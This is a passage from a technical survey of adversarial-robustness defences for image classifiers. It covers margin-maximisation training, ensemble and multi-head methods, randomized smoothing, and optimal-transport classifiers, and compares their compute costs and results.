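| AMM with higher-order gradients | 0.90% |

The higher-order gradients account for 0.56 of the 0.89 points gained, or a little under two thirds. This result is for clean images and a small network on an easy dataset, so it doesn't show how much the gradients contribute to robustness. If the version without them used settings tuned for the full method, part of the difference could also come from tuning.

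### Larger margins without much robustness

Yan and colleagues judge AMM mainly by its error on clean images and by margins estimated with DeepFool:

| Dataset and network | Error, ordinary | Error, AMM | Margin, ordinary | Margin, AMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 8.20% | 7.62% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 5.96% | 5.75% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 5.75% | 5.61% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
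| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.85% | 23.54% | 0.82 | 1.74 |

AMM increases the margin by 60 to 120% and slightly reduces clean error, an advantage over most adversarial training, which increases clean error. But the CIFAR-10 margins are still small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 margin of 0.32 only guarantees that an image withstands a change of about 1.5 levels in every value, compared with the usual budget of eight. DeepFool is the attack AMM trains against, so a different attack might find shorter perturbations.

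Focusing on the smallest margins may limit robustness. Wu and Yu trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones and tracked its margins exactly. The minimum margin kept rising during training, but the average margin fell, even after the training error reached zero. Most images became easier to attack, while those with the smallest margins became slightly safer. Wu and Yu saw similar behaviour in deep networks, though they acknowledge that the minimum and average margins don't conflict on every dataset.

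One proposal is to enlarge the average margin at the last layer while adding a penalty that stops the earlier layers from stretching distances too much. If those layers never increase a distance, the margin at the input is at least as large as the one at the last layer. The method needs no attack and no input gradients, but the penalty may also reduce the network's accuracy.

### One linear step with a constant slope

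Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, avoid most of AMM's computation by taking just one linear step. For the correct class y and a rival class i, their loss is

$$\max\left\{0,\; \gamma + \frac{f_i(x) - f_y(x)}{\lVert\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_y(x)\rVert}\right\}$$

where γ is the margin they want. If γ is 1 and the estimated margin is 0.3, the loss is 0.7. Once the estimate reaches 1, the loss is zero and training leaves that image alone. The same formula can enlarge margins at hidden layers.

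The code recomputes the slope in the denominator at every training step but treats it as a constant during the weight update. On an Nvidia P100, training took 20 to 60% longer than ordinary training. Counting passes for one rival class gives 4 units instead of 3, or 33% more, which is within that range. Elsayed and colleagues used one rival class on ImageNet but all nine on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Nine would take 12 units, so either the reported range is mainly for training with one rival class, or the GPU had spare capacity for the extra passes.

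Elsayed and colleagues also tried differentiating the slope on MNIST. This used much more GPU memory and barely changed accuracy, whereas Yan and colleagues found a large difference on the same dataset. One likely reason is that Elsayed and colleagues' convolutional network already had 99.4% accuracy with ordinary training, which left little to gain, while Yan and colleagues' network started at 98.2%.

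One-step estimates seem more useful for generalisation than for strong robustness. With 80% of the MNIST training labels replaced at random, Elsayed and colleagues' best model reached 96.4% test accuracy, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training. They also report better accuracy under attack than their baselines, by up to 14% on CIFAR-10. But in *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argue that neither this method nor AMM achieves strong robustness, because the loss near the image often gives a poor estimate of the margin.

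### MMA training needs only first derivatives

MMA training also searches for the shortest successful perturbation, δ*, but then treats it as a fixed input, as PGD training does. This works because the derivative of the margin depends only on the model's behaviour at the decision boundary.

Let L be the best wrong score minus the correct score, so that L is negative for correct decisions and zero on the boundary. At x + δ*, L is zero. If a small change in the weights lowers L there by 0.01, that point is now on the correct side and the boundary has moved outward. The distance it moved is about 0.01 divided by the slope of L at that point. For L2 margins, the derivative of the margin d is therefore

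$$\nabla_\theta\, d = -\,\frac{1}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x+\delta^*)\rVert_2}\;\nabla_\theta L(x+\delta^*)$$

The nearest point on the boundary may also shift sideways, but this doesn't change the distance to first order. Ordinary gradient descent on the loss at x + δ* therefore increases the margin, without any gradient of a gradient. (Ding and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, although they correctly lower the loss to increase the margin.)

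The classifier with f(x) = x² − w gives a quick check. At the boundary, L = w − x² has a derivative of 1 with respect to w and a slope of size 2.83 with respect to x. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.354, the exact rate at which the margin shrinks as w increases. Differentiating through DeepFool's three steps gives 0.352 but requires recording all of them. Differentiating the one-step estimate gives 0.167.

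The proof assumes a smooth loss and a unique shortest perturbation. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result, that a suitable reduction in the loss at δ* still increases the margin. Both results need the true δ*, which no practical attack can guarantee to find. Their approximation works like this:

1. Run the network on the clean images. Misclassified images go straight to the weight update.
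2. For each of the others, run PGD-10 with a budget equal to that image's estimated margin from the previous epoch.
3. Search along the direction of the resulting perturbation for the point where the decision changes, halving the search interval ten times. The distance to that point is the new margin estimate.
4. Add the perturbed image to the batch if its margin is below a chosen cap.
5. Update the weights on the clean and perturbed images, giving the perturbed ones twice the weight.

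MMA is therefore PGD training with a separate budget for each image. The PGD steps take 20 units, checking their result takes 1, the search takes 10 and the weight update takes 6. The total is 37 units, which is 12 times ordinary training and 1.6 times PGD-10. Memory must hold one set of activations if the code processes the clean and perturbed images separately, or two if it processes them together. Ding and colleagues don't report training times, but they trained their MMA and PGD models for the same number of steps.

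### Does MMA produce larger margins than PGD?

Ding and colleagues measured L2 margins on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The number after each method is its training budget or cap, in L2 length:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average margin | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| PGD, 0.5 | 89.2% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| MMA, 1.0 | 88.4% | 0.85 | 0.32 |
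| PGD, 1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 |
| MMA, 2.0 | 84.2% | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| PGD, 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 |
| MMA, 3.0 | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 |

MMA increases the average margin nine- to twelvefold, while AMM roughly doubles it. The networks and attacks differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. MMA also reduces clean accuracy much more.

MMA's advantage over PGD almost disappears when the two have similar clean accuracy. The average margin for MMA with a cap of 2.0 is only 0.02 larger than for PGD with a budget of 1.0, and its 25th-percentile margin is smaller.

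MMA's main benefit is that a badly chosen setting does less harm than in PGD training. If the training budget is larger than an image's margin, PGD training can reduce the loss at that distance while moving the decision boundary closer to the image. In a sample of 500 training images, 37.8% had margins below 0.05 after PGD training with a budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3.0. But 2.5 was a poor choice of PGD budget, as the model's 65.2% clean accuracy shows.

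The same pattern appears when the budget limits each input value separately. Ding and colleagues tested these CIFAR-10 models with 100-step PGD attacks and with adversarial examples made for other models:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| PGD, 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
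| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.6% | 46.9% | 16.6% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

MMA works with all three caps, but PGD training fails completely at a perturbation budget of 24/255. Ding and colleagues avoided this failure, with no extra computation, by raising the budget gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs. PGD training at 24/255 then reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% accuracy against attacks at 8/255.

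The TRADES model is almost six points more robust than the best MMA model at 8/255. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES model instead of training it themselves, so differences in the network or training schedule may explain part of the gap. TRADES with ten attack steps takes 27 units, ten fewer than MMA.

Attacks using the MMA models' own gradients also overstate the models' robustness. With a cap of 32/255, accuracy at 8/255 was 50.2% under those attacks alone and fell to 47.2% when the test also included adversarial examples made for other models. AutoAttack would be a better basis for choosing between MMA and TRADES.

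If the perturbation budget is known, PGD-10 or TRADES is the better use of compute. MMA makes more sense when the budget is uncertain, because one MMA run takes 37 units per training step, while two PGD-10 runs at different budgets together take 46.

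## Training several models or several heads

The defences described so far each train a single network. An *ensemble* combines several networks, called sub-models, usually by averaging their class probabilities. An attacker then has to find one perturbation that fools the whole ensemble.

Training N networks of the same size takes N times the computation of training one, and some methods that make the networks differ from each other need even more. Attacking the networks as a group also multiplies peak memory by N on a single card. Making each network smaller reduces both, as does letting the networks share their lower layers and differ only in the final ones, called heads. In the best-documented example, five heads take less than half the arithmetic of five networks.

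### Why a group might be harder to fool

Suppose an ensemble averages the outputs of two networks, and each network gives a picture of a ship a 90% probability of being a ship and 10% of being a truck. If a perturbation lowers the first network's ship probability to 20% and leaves the second's at 90%, the average is 55%, so the ensemble still classifies the picture as a ship. If the same perturbation lowers both probabilities to 20%, the ensemble misclassifies the picture, as a single network would.

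The benefit therefore depends on how well perturbations transfer from one network to another. A linear approximation shows how much diversity can achieve. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two networks' input gradients, both of length 1, with cosine similarity c. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can raise the average loss by

$$\varepsilon\left\lVert \frac{g_1+g_2}{2}\right\rVert_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

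This is the full ε if the gradients point the same way, 0.71ε if two gradients are at right angles, and ε/√N if N gradients are all at right angles to each other.

That gain is far too small to make ordinary networks robust. In the margin measurements above, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's average L2 margin was about a nineteenth of the L2 length of a change of eight levels in every pixel value. By the linear estimate, an ensemble would need roughly 370 networks with perpendicular gradients for its margin to match that length.

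Ordinary networks don't have perpendicular gradients. In *Ensemble-in-One*, Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021) point out that independently trained networks learn similar features, so they tend to share weaknesses. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) averaged two ordinary networks and attacked the pair with perturbations of up to 8/255. The pair appeared to keep 38% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but kept only 2% under 500 steps, no better than a single network's 4%.

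In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) give a theoretical argument for averaging networks that already have some robustness. They prove that two averaged networks make fewer errors than one on similar images from different classes, such as a ship and a truck that look alike, provided that each network performs acceptably on such images. But the proof covers only fully connected networks, and it compares the pair with a single network the size of one member, which needs half the computation. A single network of twice that size might do just as well.

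### What N networks cost

One unit is again the arithmetic of one forward pass on a batch, here through one sub-model. PGD-10 takes 23 units for one network and 23N for N networks. Memory use depends on what the attack targets.

If each of N networks trains against its own attack, the runs are independent. One GPU can train them one after another with the peak memory of a single network, or N GPUs can train them all in parallel in the time of one run.

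*ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) took separate training furthest, with 72 networks for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100. Each was trained on images transformed in a different way, for example by rotation or denoising. CIFAR-100 got fewer networks because of the computation required. These networks need no attack during training, so training 22 of them takes 66 units, almost as much as training three networks with PGD-10. The ensembles mostly beat PGD training against attackers who didn't know about the defence. Meng and colleagues also attacked an ensemble with full knowledge of it, but they used FGSM, which is a weak test.

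If the attack targets the averaged output, every attack step must run all N networks forward and backward. The arithmetic is still 23N units, but a single card must hold N sets of activations. For five copies of the WideResNet-28-10 in the earlier estimates, the activations take about 12 GB instead of 2.3 GB.

With one card per network, each card needs only enough memory for one network, and the cards exchange only class probabilities and image gradients. On a single card, the code can run all the networks forward without storing activations, average their outputs, and then rerun one network at a time for its backward pass. This adds one forward pass per network to every attack step and to the weight update, which raises the compute for PGD-10 from 23N to 34N units.

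Some methods also compare the networks in pairs. N networks form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so three form 3, five form 10 and eight form 28. Once two networks' input gradients have been computed, comparing them takes only a few thousand multiplications per image. The extra pairs add much computation only if each one needs its own passes through a network.

### Attacking two networks as one

Grefenstette and colleagues tested whether a joint attack is worth the memory. They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with seven attack steps and compared these models at 8/255:

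| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 500-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 95% | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 95% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 84% | 44% |
| One larger adversarially trained network | 85% | 47% |
| Two networks, attacked and trained separately | – | 47% |
| Two networks, attacked and trained jointly | 87% | 52% |

Judged by the number of passes, joint and separate training take the same amount of arithmetic, so the joint attack's five-point gain requires only extra memory.

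The larger network has 1.5 times as many channels as the original. The weights and arithmetic of a convolutional layer grow with the square of the number of channels, so the larger network takes about 2.25 times the computation of the original. That is slightly more than two networks take, which makes it a fair comparison for the jointly trained pair. It needs only 1.5 times the activation memory of the original, but it is five points less robust than the pair. Grefenstette and colleagues report no training times, so these costs are estimates calculated from the number of channels.

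Going from two networks to four doubled the computation again and raised clean accuracy by one percentage point, but accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed at 52%. Under the strongest attack tested, the four-network ensemble's accuracy was 49.7%.

The four networks had also become dependent on each other. Tested alone, they classified between 49% and 79% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.6% for the ensemble. A user therefore can't save time by keeping only the best one, and every prediction takes four times as long as with a single network.

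### Pushing the networks apart

A joint attack encourages diversity only indirectly. Other methods add a term to the loss that rewards it:

- *ADP*, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2019, rewards differences between the networks' predictions. It uses only the class probabilities from the ordinary forward pass, so it takes 3N units.
- *GAL*, from Kariyappa and Qureshi in the same year, penalises the cosine similarity between the networks' input gradients, which is the c in the formula above. It needs double backpropagation, which takes 6 units per network.
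- *TRS* (2021) also penalises this similarity, and adds a penalty on the size of the gradients.
- *DVERGE* (2020) trains each network on examples that expose the weaknesses of the others.

The TRS loss averages one term over all pairs of sub-models F_i and F_j:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L_{CE}(F_i(x),y) + \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} L_{TRS}(F_i,F_j,x,\delta)$$

Computing each network's gradient once and reusing it for every pair takes 6N units, or 48 for eight networks. Code that recomputes both gradients for every pair runs the calculation N − 1 times per network, which raises the total for eight networks to 336. Both figures grow if the code also searches within a distance δ of each image for places where the loss is steeper.

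DVERGE can't avoid the growth in this way, because each pair needs its own passes:

1. Pick two unrelated training images, such as a ship and a frog.
2. For each network, run a PGD attack that alters the ship until its activations at one randomly chosen layer resemble the frog's. A person still sees a ship, but this network processes it much like a frog.
3. Train every other network to label the altered image "ship".

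With ten attack steps, finding one network's examples takes up to 20 units for the attack and 1 for the frog's activations. The network then trains on N − 1 batches from the others, at 3 units each. The total is at most

$$N\big(21 + 3(N-1)\big) = 3N^2 + 18N$$

which is 81 units for three networks and 336 for eight. The quadratic part dominates only in large ensembles. Going from four networks to eight multiplies the total by 2.8, not 4.

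### Many paths through one network

Cai and colleagues designed Ensemble-in-One to keep DVERGE's training method without the growth in computation as models are added. It replaces each of the 21 convolutional layers in a small ResNet-20 with two copies, and a random gate selects one copy of each layer for every pass. This creates 2²¹ (about two million) possible paths through the network. Each training step picks three paths and trains them on each other's weaknesses, as in DVERGE. After training, the user extracts a single path, fine-tunes it and discards the rest.

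Cai and colleagues compare how the methods' requirements grow rather than reporting hours or gigabytes. In the table, n is the number of copies of each layer and p is the number of paths per training step. The last two columns come from the pass count.

| Method | Memory | Training | Prediction | Units, 3 networks | Units, 8 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | N | N | N | 9 | 24 |
| GAL | N | N | N | 18 | 48 |
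| DVERGE | N | N² | N | 81 | 336 |
| Ensemble-in-One | less than n | p² | 1 | 81 (3 paths) | – |

For comparison, joint PGD-10 training takes 69 units for three networks and 184 for eight. DVERGE could use less memory than the table shows, because each network has its own loss and a careful implementation can update the networks one at a time, storing only one set of activations.

A single path from Ensemble-in-One had 88.5% clean accuracy and 51.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 levels. Cai and colleagues report that it beats ensembles of eight networks trained with the earlier methods. Running one path instead of eight networks saves computation at prediction time, but the test budget is only a third of the usual one. The PGD-7 model that Finlay and Oberman trained at 2/255 had 83.2% accuracy at that budget and took 17 units per step instead of 81, though on a different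 network.

The two million paths are also less diverse than they might seem. They share most of their weights, and perturbations transfer between them much more easily than between DVERGE's separate networks. Using three copies of each layer instead of two created far more paths, but accuracy fell to 48.2%. With adversarial training added to both, Cai and colleagues' method did no better than DVERGE.

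### Ensembles under AutoAttack

Deng and Mu tested the four diversity methods on CIFAR-10 with eight ResNet-20s each and a budget of 8/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 85.1% | 39.2% |
| GAL | 80.9% | 36.8% |
| ADP | 82.1% | 35.5% |
| TRS | 83.2% | 9.1% |

An ensemble's score also depends on how it combines its networks' outputs. GAL's score fell from 36.8% to 9.3% when the ensemble used the highest probability that any network gave to each class instead of the average.

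These figures are below the 50.5% of a ResNet-18 trained with PGD and weight averaging, but a ResNet-20 is a far smaller network. A ResNet-110 takes 0.256 billion multiplications per image, and a ResNet-20 has about a sixth as many layers, so its forward pass should take about 0.04 billion. A ResNet-18 takes 0.56 billion, more than eight ResNet-20s combined.

A DVERGE step with eight ResNet-20s can take about as much computation as a PGD-10 step with one ResNet-18. The DVERGE step takes up to 336 units of 0.04 billion multiplications, or about 14 billion per image, and the PGD-10 step takes 23 units of 0.56 billion, or about 13 billion. The ResNet-18 was five points more robust than the DVERGE ensemble without weight averaging and eleven points more robust with it. On this evidence, one larger network uses the computation better than eight tiny ones, although the number of epochs may differ.

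The methods that need less computation are harder to judge. Deng and Mu's ADP ensemble, which scored 35.5%, probably included adversarial training as well. That score would be remarkable for ADP alone, which by the count above would take only 1 billion multiplications per image. In tests by Cai and colleagues, single networks from ADP ensembles had 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7 levels. With a joint attack added, ADP would need about as much computation as any other jointly attacked ensemble.

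Deng and Mu's own addition, *iGAT*, perturbs images to fool the whole ensemble, then assigns each one to a single network, usually one that already handles it relatively well. This raised ADP to 40.4%, but DVERGE only to 39.5%. Each attack step still runs all eight networks, which takes 16 units.

### Five small networks against one deep one

Training several small networks instead of one large one can be worthwhile if each trains quickly. Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, report that five small networks outperformed one PGD-trained ResNet-110 in a fraction of the training time.

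*Boosting* trains networks one after another, putting more weight each time on the examples that earlier networks get wrong. Abernethy and colleagues prove a robust version of the classical boosting guarantee. Suppose that, for any weighting of the training examples, there is a network that classifies slightly more than half of them by weight correctly under every allowed perturbation. Then some weighted vote of such networks does so for all the training examples. The guarantee doesn't extend to new images, and a PGD attack can't confirm that the condition holds.

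In practice, each stage works as follows:

1. Start the new network from the weights of the previous one, and set the learning rate high again so that it moves away from them.
2. Train it with seven-step PGD to reduce the loss of the whole ensemble, meaning the sum of its own scores and those of the earlier networks.
3. For the earlier networks, look up the scores they gave to the clean image instead of running them on the perturbed one.

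The third step saves most of the computation because the attack only has to run the new network. It also saves memory, since the GPU only has to hold one network's activations. The step is an approximation because it ignores how the perturbation would change the earlier networks' scores.

On CIFAR-10 the five stages last 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 epochs, 310 in total. A ResNet-20 epoch takes about a sixth of the arithmetic of a ResNet-110 epoch, so the whole ensemble takes as much arithmetic as 52 epochs of ResNet-110. With the somewhat larger ResNet-32, the figure is 86. Running all the earlier networks at every attack step would roughly quadruple the computation in the attacks, because the longest stages come last, when there are the most networks to run.

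Training N networks takes N times the computation of training one if they are all the same size and train for equally long. The ensembles save time by using smaller networks, inherited weights and stored scores.

Their advantage in accuracy is small. These are the CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD with ten restarts:

| Budget | One ResNet-110 | Five ResNet-20s | Five ResNet-32s |
|---|---|---|---|
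| 2/255 | 69.0% | 69.2% | 70.1% |
| 4/255 | 63.4% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| 8/255 | 46.0% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| 16/255 | 28.9% | 27.4% | 29.7% |

The ResNet-32 ensemble leads by 0.8 to 1.4 points at every budget, but the ResNet-20 ensemble leads only at the smallest. There is no AutoAttack result.

Abernethy and colleagues also compared accuracy during training and found the ensemble well ahead throughout. They describe this as a comparison at equal wall-clock time, but the graph's caption gives the horizontal axis in epochs. If the caption is right, the ensemble's lead at equal time would be even larger, because its epochs are shorter.

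ResNet-110 is a weak baseline, though, because it is very deep but narrow, with only 1.7 million weights compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Extra width helps adversarial training, so a wider single network might well beat both. The ensemble also takes longer to make predictions, as five ResNet-32s need about 40% more arithmetic per prediction than one ResNet-110.

### Several heads on one network

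If the networks share their lower layers, the machine runs those layers only once. When each of L heads contains a share h of one network's arithmetic, the total is

$$1 + (L-1)h$$

times the arithmetic of a single network. Five heads that each contain a third of the network take 2.3 times the arithmetic, compared with 5 times for five networks.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2022) built such a network in *On Multi-Head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* and trained it with a method they call *SPACTE*. They split a ResNet-110 after the second of its three groups of layers and gave it five copies of the third group. The five-head network takes 0.594 billion multiplications per image, almost exactly the figure the formula gives.

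Activation memory should fall even more than arithmetic. In a ResNet-110, each layer in the third group outputs a quarter as many numbers as a layer in the first, so the third group holds only about a seventh of the activations. Five heads should therefore need about 1.6 times the activation memory of one network. They have about four times as many weights, because the last group contains most of them, but all these weights take up less than 30 MB.

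SPACTE penalises the cosine similarity between the weights of each pair of heads to make the heads differ. The penalty doesn't involve any images, so applying it to all ten pairs adds almost no computation. Each head also determines how much each training image counts in training the next head. Easier images count most at first, and harder ones count more as training goes on.

### Training with noise

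SPACTE doesn't defend against PGD examples. It is a method for *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

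can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, the radius R is 0.84. Averaging several networks reduces the random variation in their predictions, which tends to raise p_A and therefore the radius.

The simplest way to train for this is to add noise to each image and then train as usual. Fang and colleagues call this *Gaussian* training. *Consistency* training adds a penalty when the network gives different answers for different noisy copies of the same image. Their CIFAR-10 measurements, on one RTX 3060 with σ = 1, were as follows:

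| Model | Billion multiplications | Gaussian, seconds per epoch | Consistency, seconds per epoch | Average radius, Gaussian | Average radius, Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.256 | 39.6 | 78.2 | 0.532 | 0.778 |
| Five networks | 1.280 | 198.0 | 390.8 | 0.601 | 0.809 |
| Five heads | 0.594 | 155.5 | 154.6 | 0.656 | 0.830 |

A network with five heads needs 46% of the arithmetic of five separate networks, but with Gaussian training it takes 79% of the time. This is probably because SPACTE always uses two noisy copies of each image to judge how hard the image is, while Gaussian training uses one. Consistency training already uses two, so the comparison is fair there, and the five-head network takes only 40% of the time. It takes about 155 seconds per epoch with either method, which is consistent with it processing two copies in both cases.

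That 40% is slightly better than the calculated figure. The upper layers probably take less than a third of the running time, because the heads handle small arrays and a GPU spends part of its time moving data in and out of memory.

The larger radius seems to come from SPACTE's training method rather than from the heads. When Fang and colleagues used the method to train five complete networks with Gaussian noise, the average radius was 0.675, compared with 0.656 for five heads and 0.601 for five networks trained separately. Sharing the lower layers therefore saves a lot of computation with only a small loss of robustness.

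A better loss for a single network can still help more than extra heads. One network with Consistency training has an average radius of 0.778 and takes 78 seconds per epoch, while five heads with Gaussian training have a smaller radius and take twice as long. The average radius can also rise while accuracy falls. With *SmoothMix*, a third training method, five heads raised the average radius from 0.826 to 0.870 but lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy from 43.4% to 38.4%.

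### Certification time

Calculating the radius for one image, called *certification*, requires estimating p_A from 100,000 noisy copies of the image. This takes about eleven times the maximum number of forward passes that AutoAttack needs. Certification took 17.3 seconds per image for one Gaussian-trained network, 91.3 seconds for five networks and 30.3 seconds for five heads. Five heads take a third of the time of five networks because they share the lower layers, which run only once for all five.

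Fang and colleagues certified only 500 of the 10,000 test images, which took 2.4 hours for one network, 12.7 for five networks and 4.2 for five heads. Even so, certifying one network or five networks took longer than training them. At the same rate, the full test set would take about two days for one network, ten and a half for five networks and three and a half for five heads.

### Would heads work with PGD?

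These radii cannot be compared directly with robust accuracy under PGD, because certification gives a guarantee for L2 perturbations, while a PGD test gives no guarantee and usually limits the change to each input value. An average L2 radius of 0.656 corresponds to changing every value by only three levels.

PGD-10 training with five such heads would take about 53 units by the pass count, compared with 115 for five networks and 23 for one. But heads may help less against an attacker than against random noise. Noise affects the heads somewhat differently, so averaging removes part of the error. An attacker can look for a perturbation that corrupts the shared layers and misleads all the heads. The paths in Ensemble-in-One have the same weakness.

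Fang and colleagues had already tried a design that needs less computation in 2020, with several copies of only the last linear layer. They say it improves robustness with and without adversarial training. In a ResNet-18, that layer takes about 5,000 multiplications out of 0.56 billion, so extra copies would leave PGD-10 at 23 units. Prediction also takes no more computation than before, because the network uses only one copy at a time.

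## Training classifiers with optimal transport

Optimal transport studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement of mass, measured by how much mass moves and how far. Several defences use it to train a single network. *OT-Classifier* gives the network's internal codes a fixed distribution, *Sinkhorn adversarial training* keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close together, and the *hinge-regularised Wasserstein classifier* pushes the classes apart.

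The transport calculation takes very little computation. The strongest version of OT-Classifier and all Sinkhorn training also run a PGD attack, which takes up most of each training step. The Wasserstein classifier needs no attack, but it has to keep its weight matrices close to orthogonal. In an early design, this requires about 80% more multiplications than ordinary training, while recent implementations reportedly add about 10% to the running time.

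### Two piles of sand

Suppose half a kilogram of sand lies at position 0 on a line and another half at position 4, and we want half a kilogram at position 1 and half at position 6. Moving the sand from 0 to 1 and from 4 to 6 costs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Moving it from 0 to 6 and from 4 to 1 costs 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. The cheaper plan is the best one, so the *Wasserstein distance* between the two arrangements is 1.5. In general, for two distributions μ and ν,

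$$W(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\pi}\,\lVert x-z\rVert$$

where the plan π specifies how much mass goes from each x to each z. With n points on each side, a plan is a table of n × n numbers.

The same distance can be computed without a plan. A function is *1-Lipschitz* if its outputs never differ by more than the distance between its inputs. Among all such functions, the largest possible difference between the average of f over one distribution and its average over the other is exactly the Wasserstein distance:

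$$W(\mu,\nu)=\max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}[f(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]$$

For the sand, f(x) = x reaches this maximum. Its average is 2 over the first arrangement and 3.5 over the second, so the difference is again 1.5. Because f can be a neural network, this version works for images, where finding the best plan over the whole distribution would be infeasible.

### OT-Classifier

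*Optimal Transport Classifier* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. An encoder network compresses each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 values to a code of 16 numbers, and a classifier network labels the code.

Compression alone doesn't make the network robust. When Li and colleagues trained only the encoder and classifier, the network was about as vulnerable as an undefended one on CIFAR-10 and more vulnerable on MNIST. They therefore added a third network, the discriminator, which pushes the codes towards a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The discriminator, with its weights clipped to limit its slope, serves as f in the formula above. The difference between its average scores for Gaussian samples and for image codes therefore estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

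Each batch involves three updates:

1. Encode the images, draw an equal number of random Gaussian codes, and update the discriminator to widen the gap between its average scores for the two sets.
2. Update the encoder and the classifier to reduce the ordinary classification loss.
3. Update the encoder again to raise the discriminator's scores for the image codes, which narrows the gap.

The discriminator processes only 16 numbers per image, so the encoder probably does nearly all the arithmetic. Update 1 needs one forward pass through the encoder, or 1 unit. Update 2 is an ordinary training step of 3 units, though it can reuse the forward pass from update 1 because the encoder hasn't changed yet. Update 3 takes another 3 units and can't reuse a forward pass, because the encoder's weights have changed. The total is 6 or 7 units, which is twice the computation of ordinary training or slightly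 more. Combining updates 2 and 3 would reduce the total to about 3.

The discriminator adds no computation at prediction time, because labelling a new image takes only the encoder and the classifier. Training uses the discriminator only to measure how closely the codes follow a Gaussian.

### Adding PGD to OT-Classifier

None of the three updates uses an attacked image. Li and colleagues prove that, if the codes exactly follow the Gaussian, minimising the classification loss also minimises the transport cost between the true labels and the network's outputs. Their theorem covers only clean images, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker.

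The version that Li and colleagues found most robust overall therefore adds PGD training. They don't report the number of attack steps, training times or memory use. With ten steps, the attack takes 20 units. If the three updates then use the attacked images instead of the clean ones, the total is 26 or 27 units. Standard PGD-10 training takes 23, so the transport part adds 13 to 17%.

In the results below, the budget is a fraction of the full brightness range, so 0.03 is about eight levels. STL-10 is a small set of larger colour images.

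| Dataset | Budget | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | OT-Classifier with PGD, clean | OT-Classifier with PGD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 35.4% | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 82.6% | 42.3% | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| STL-10 | 0.03 | 63.6% | 36.8% | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.01 | 57.3% | 26.5% | 54.6% | 36.7% |

A nine-point gain on CIFAR-10 for about 15% more computation would be excellent, but the result is doubtful because the MNIST baseline is far too weak. That baseline scored 35.4%, whereas Mądry and colleagues reported about 89% for their own network at the same perturbation size, so the baseline model was probably badly trained.

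Under the largest perturbations on CIFAR-10, OT-Classifier did better without adversarial training than with it. This is suspicious, because a network that has never trained on attacked images should normally do worse. Its gradients probably gave PGD a poor direction to follow, as in the 2019 model whose gradients rounded to zero. The paper predates AutoAttack, which would help to test this explanation.

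OT-Classifier also needs tuning. Li and colleagues trained and attacked models with several code lengths and found that the best was 16 for CIFAR-10, 20 for Tiny-ImageNet and 4 for MNIST. The strength of the discriminator's penalty is another setting to choose.

### Sinkhorn adversarial training

*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2021) adds a transport-based distance to the training loss. For each batch, the method attacks the images with PGD and measures the distance between the set of network outputs for the clean images and the set for the attacked images. It adds this distance to the ordinary loss on the attacked images.

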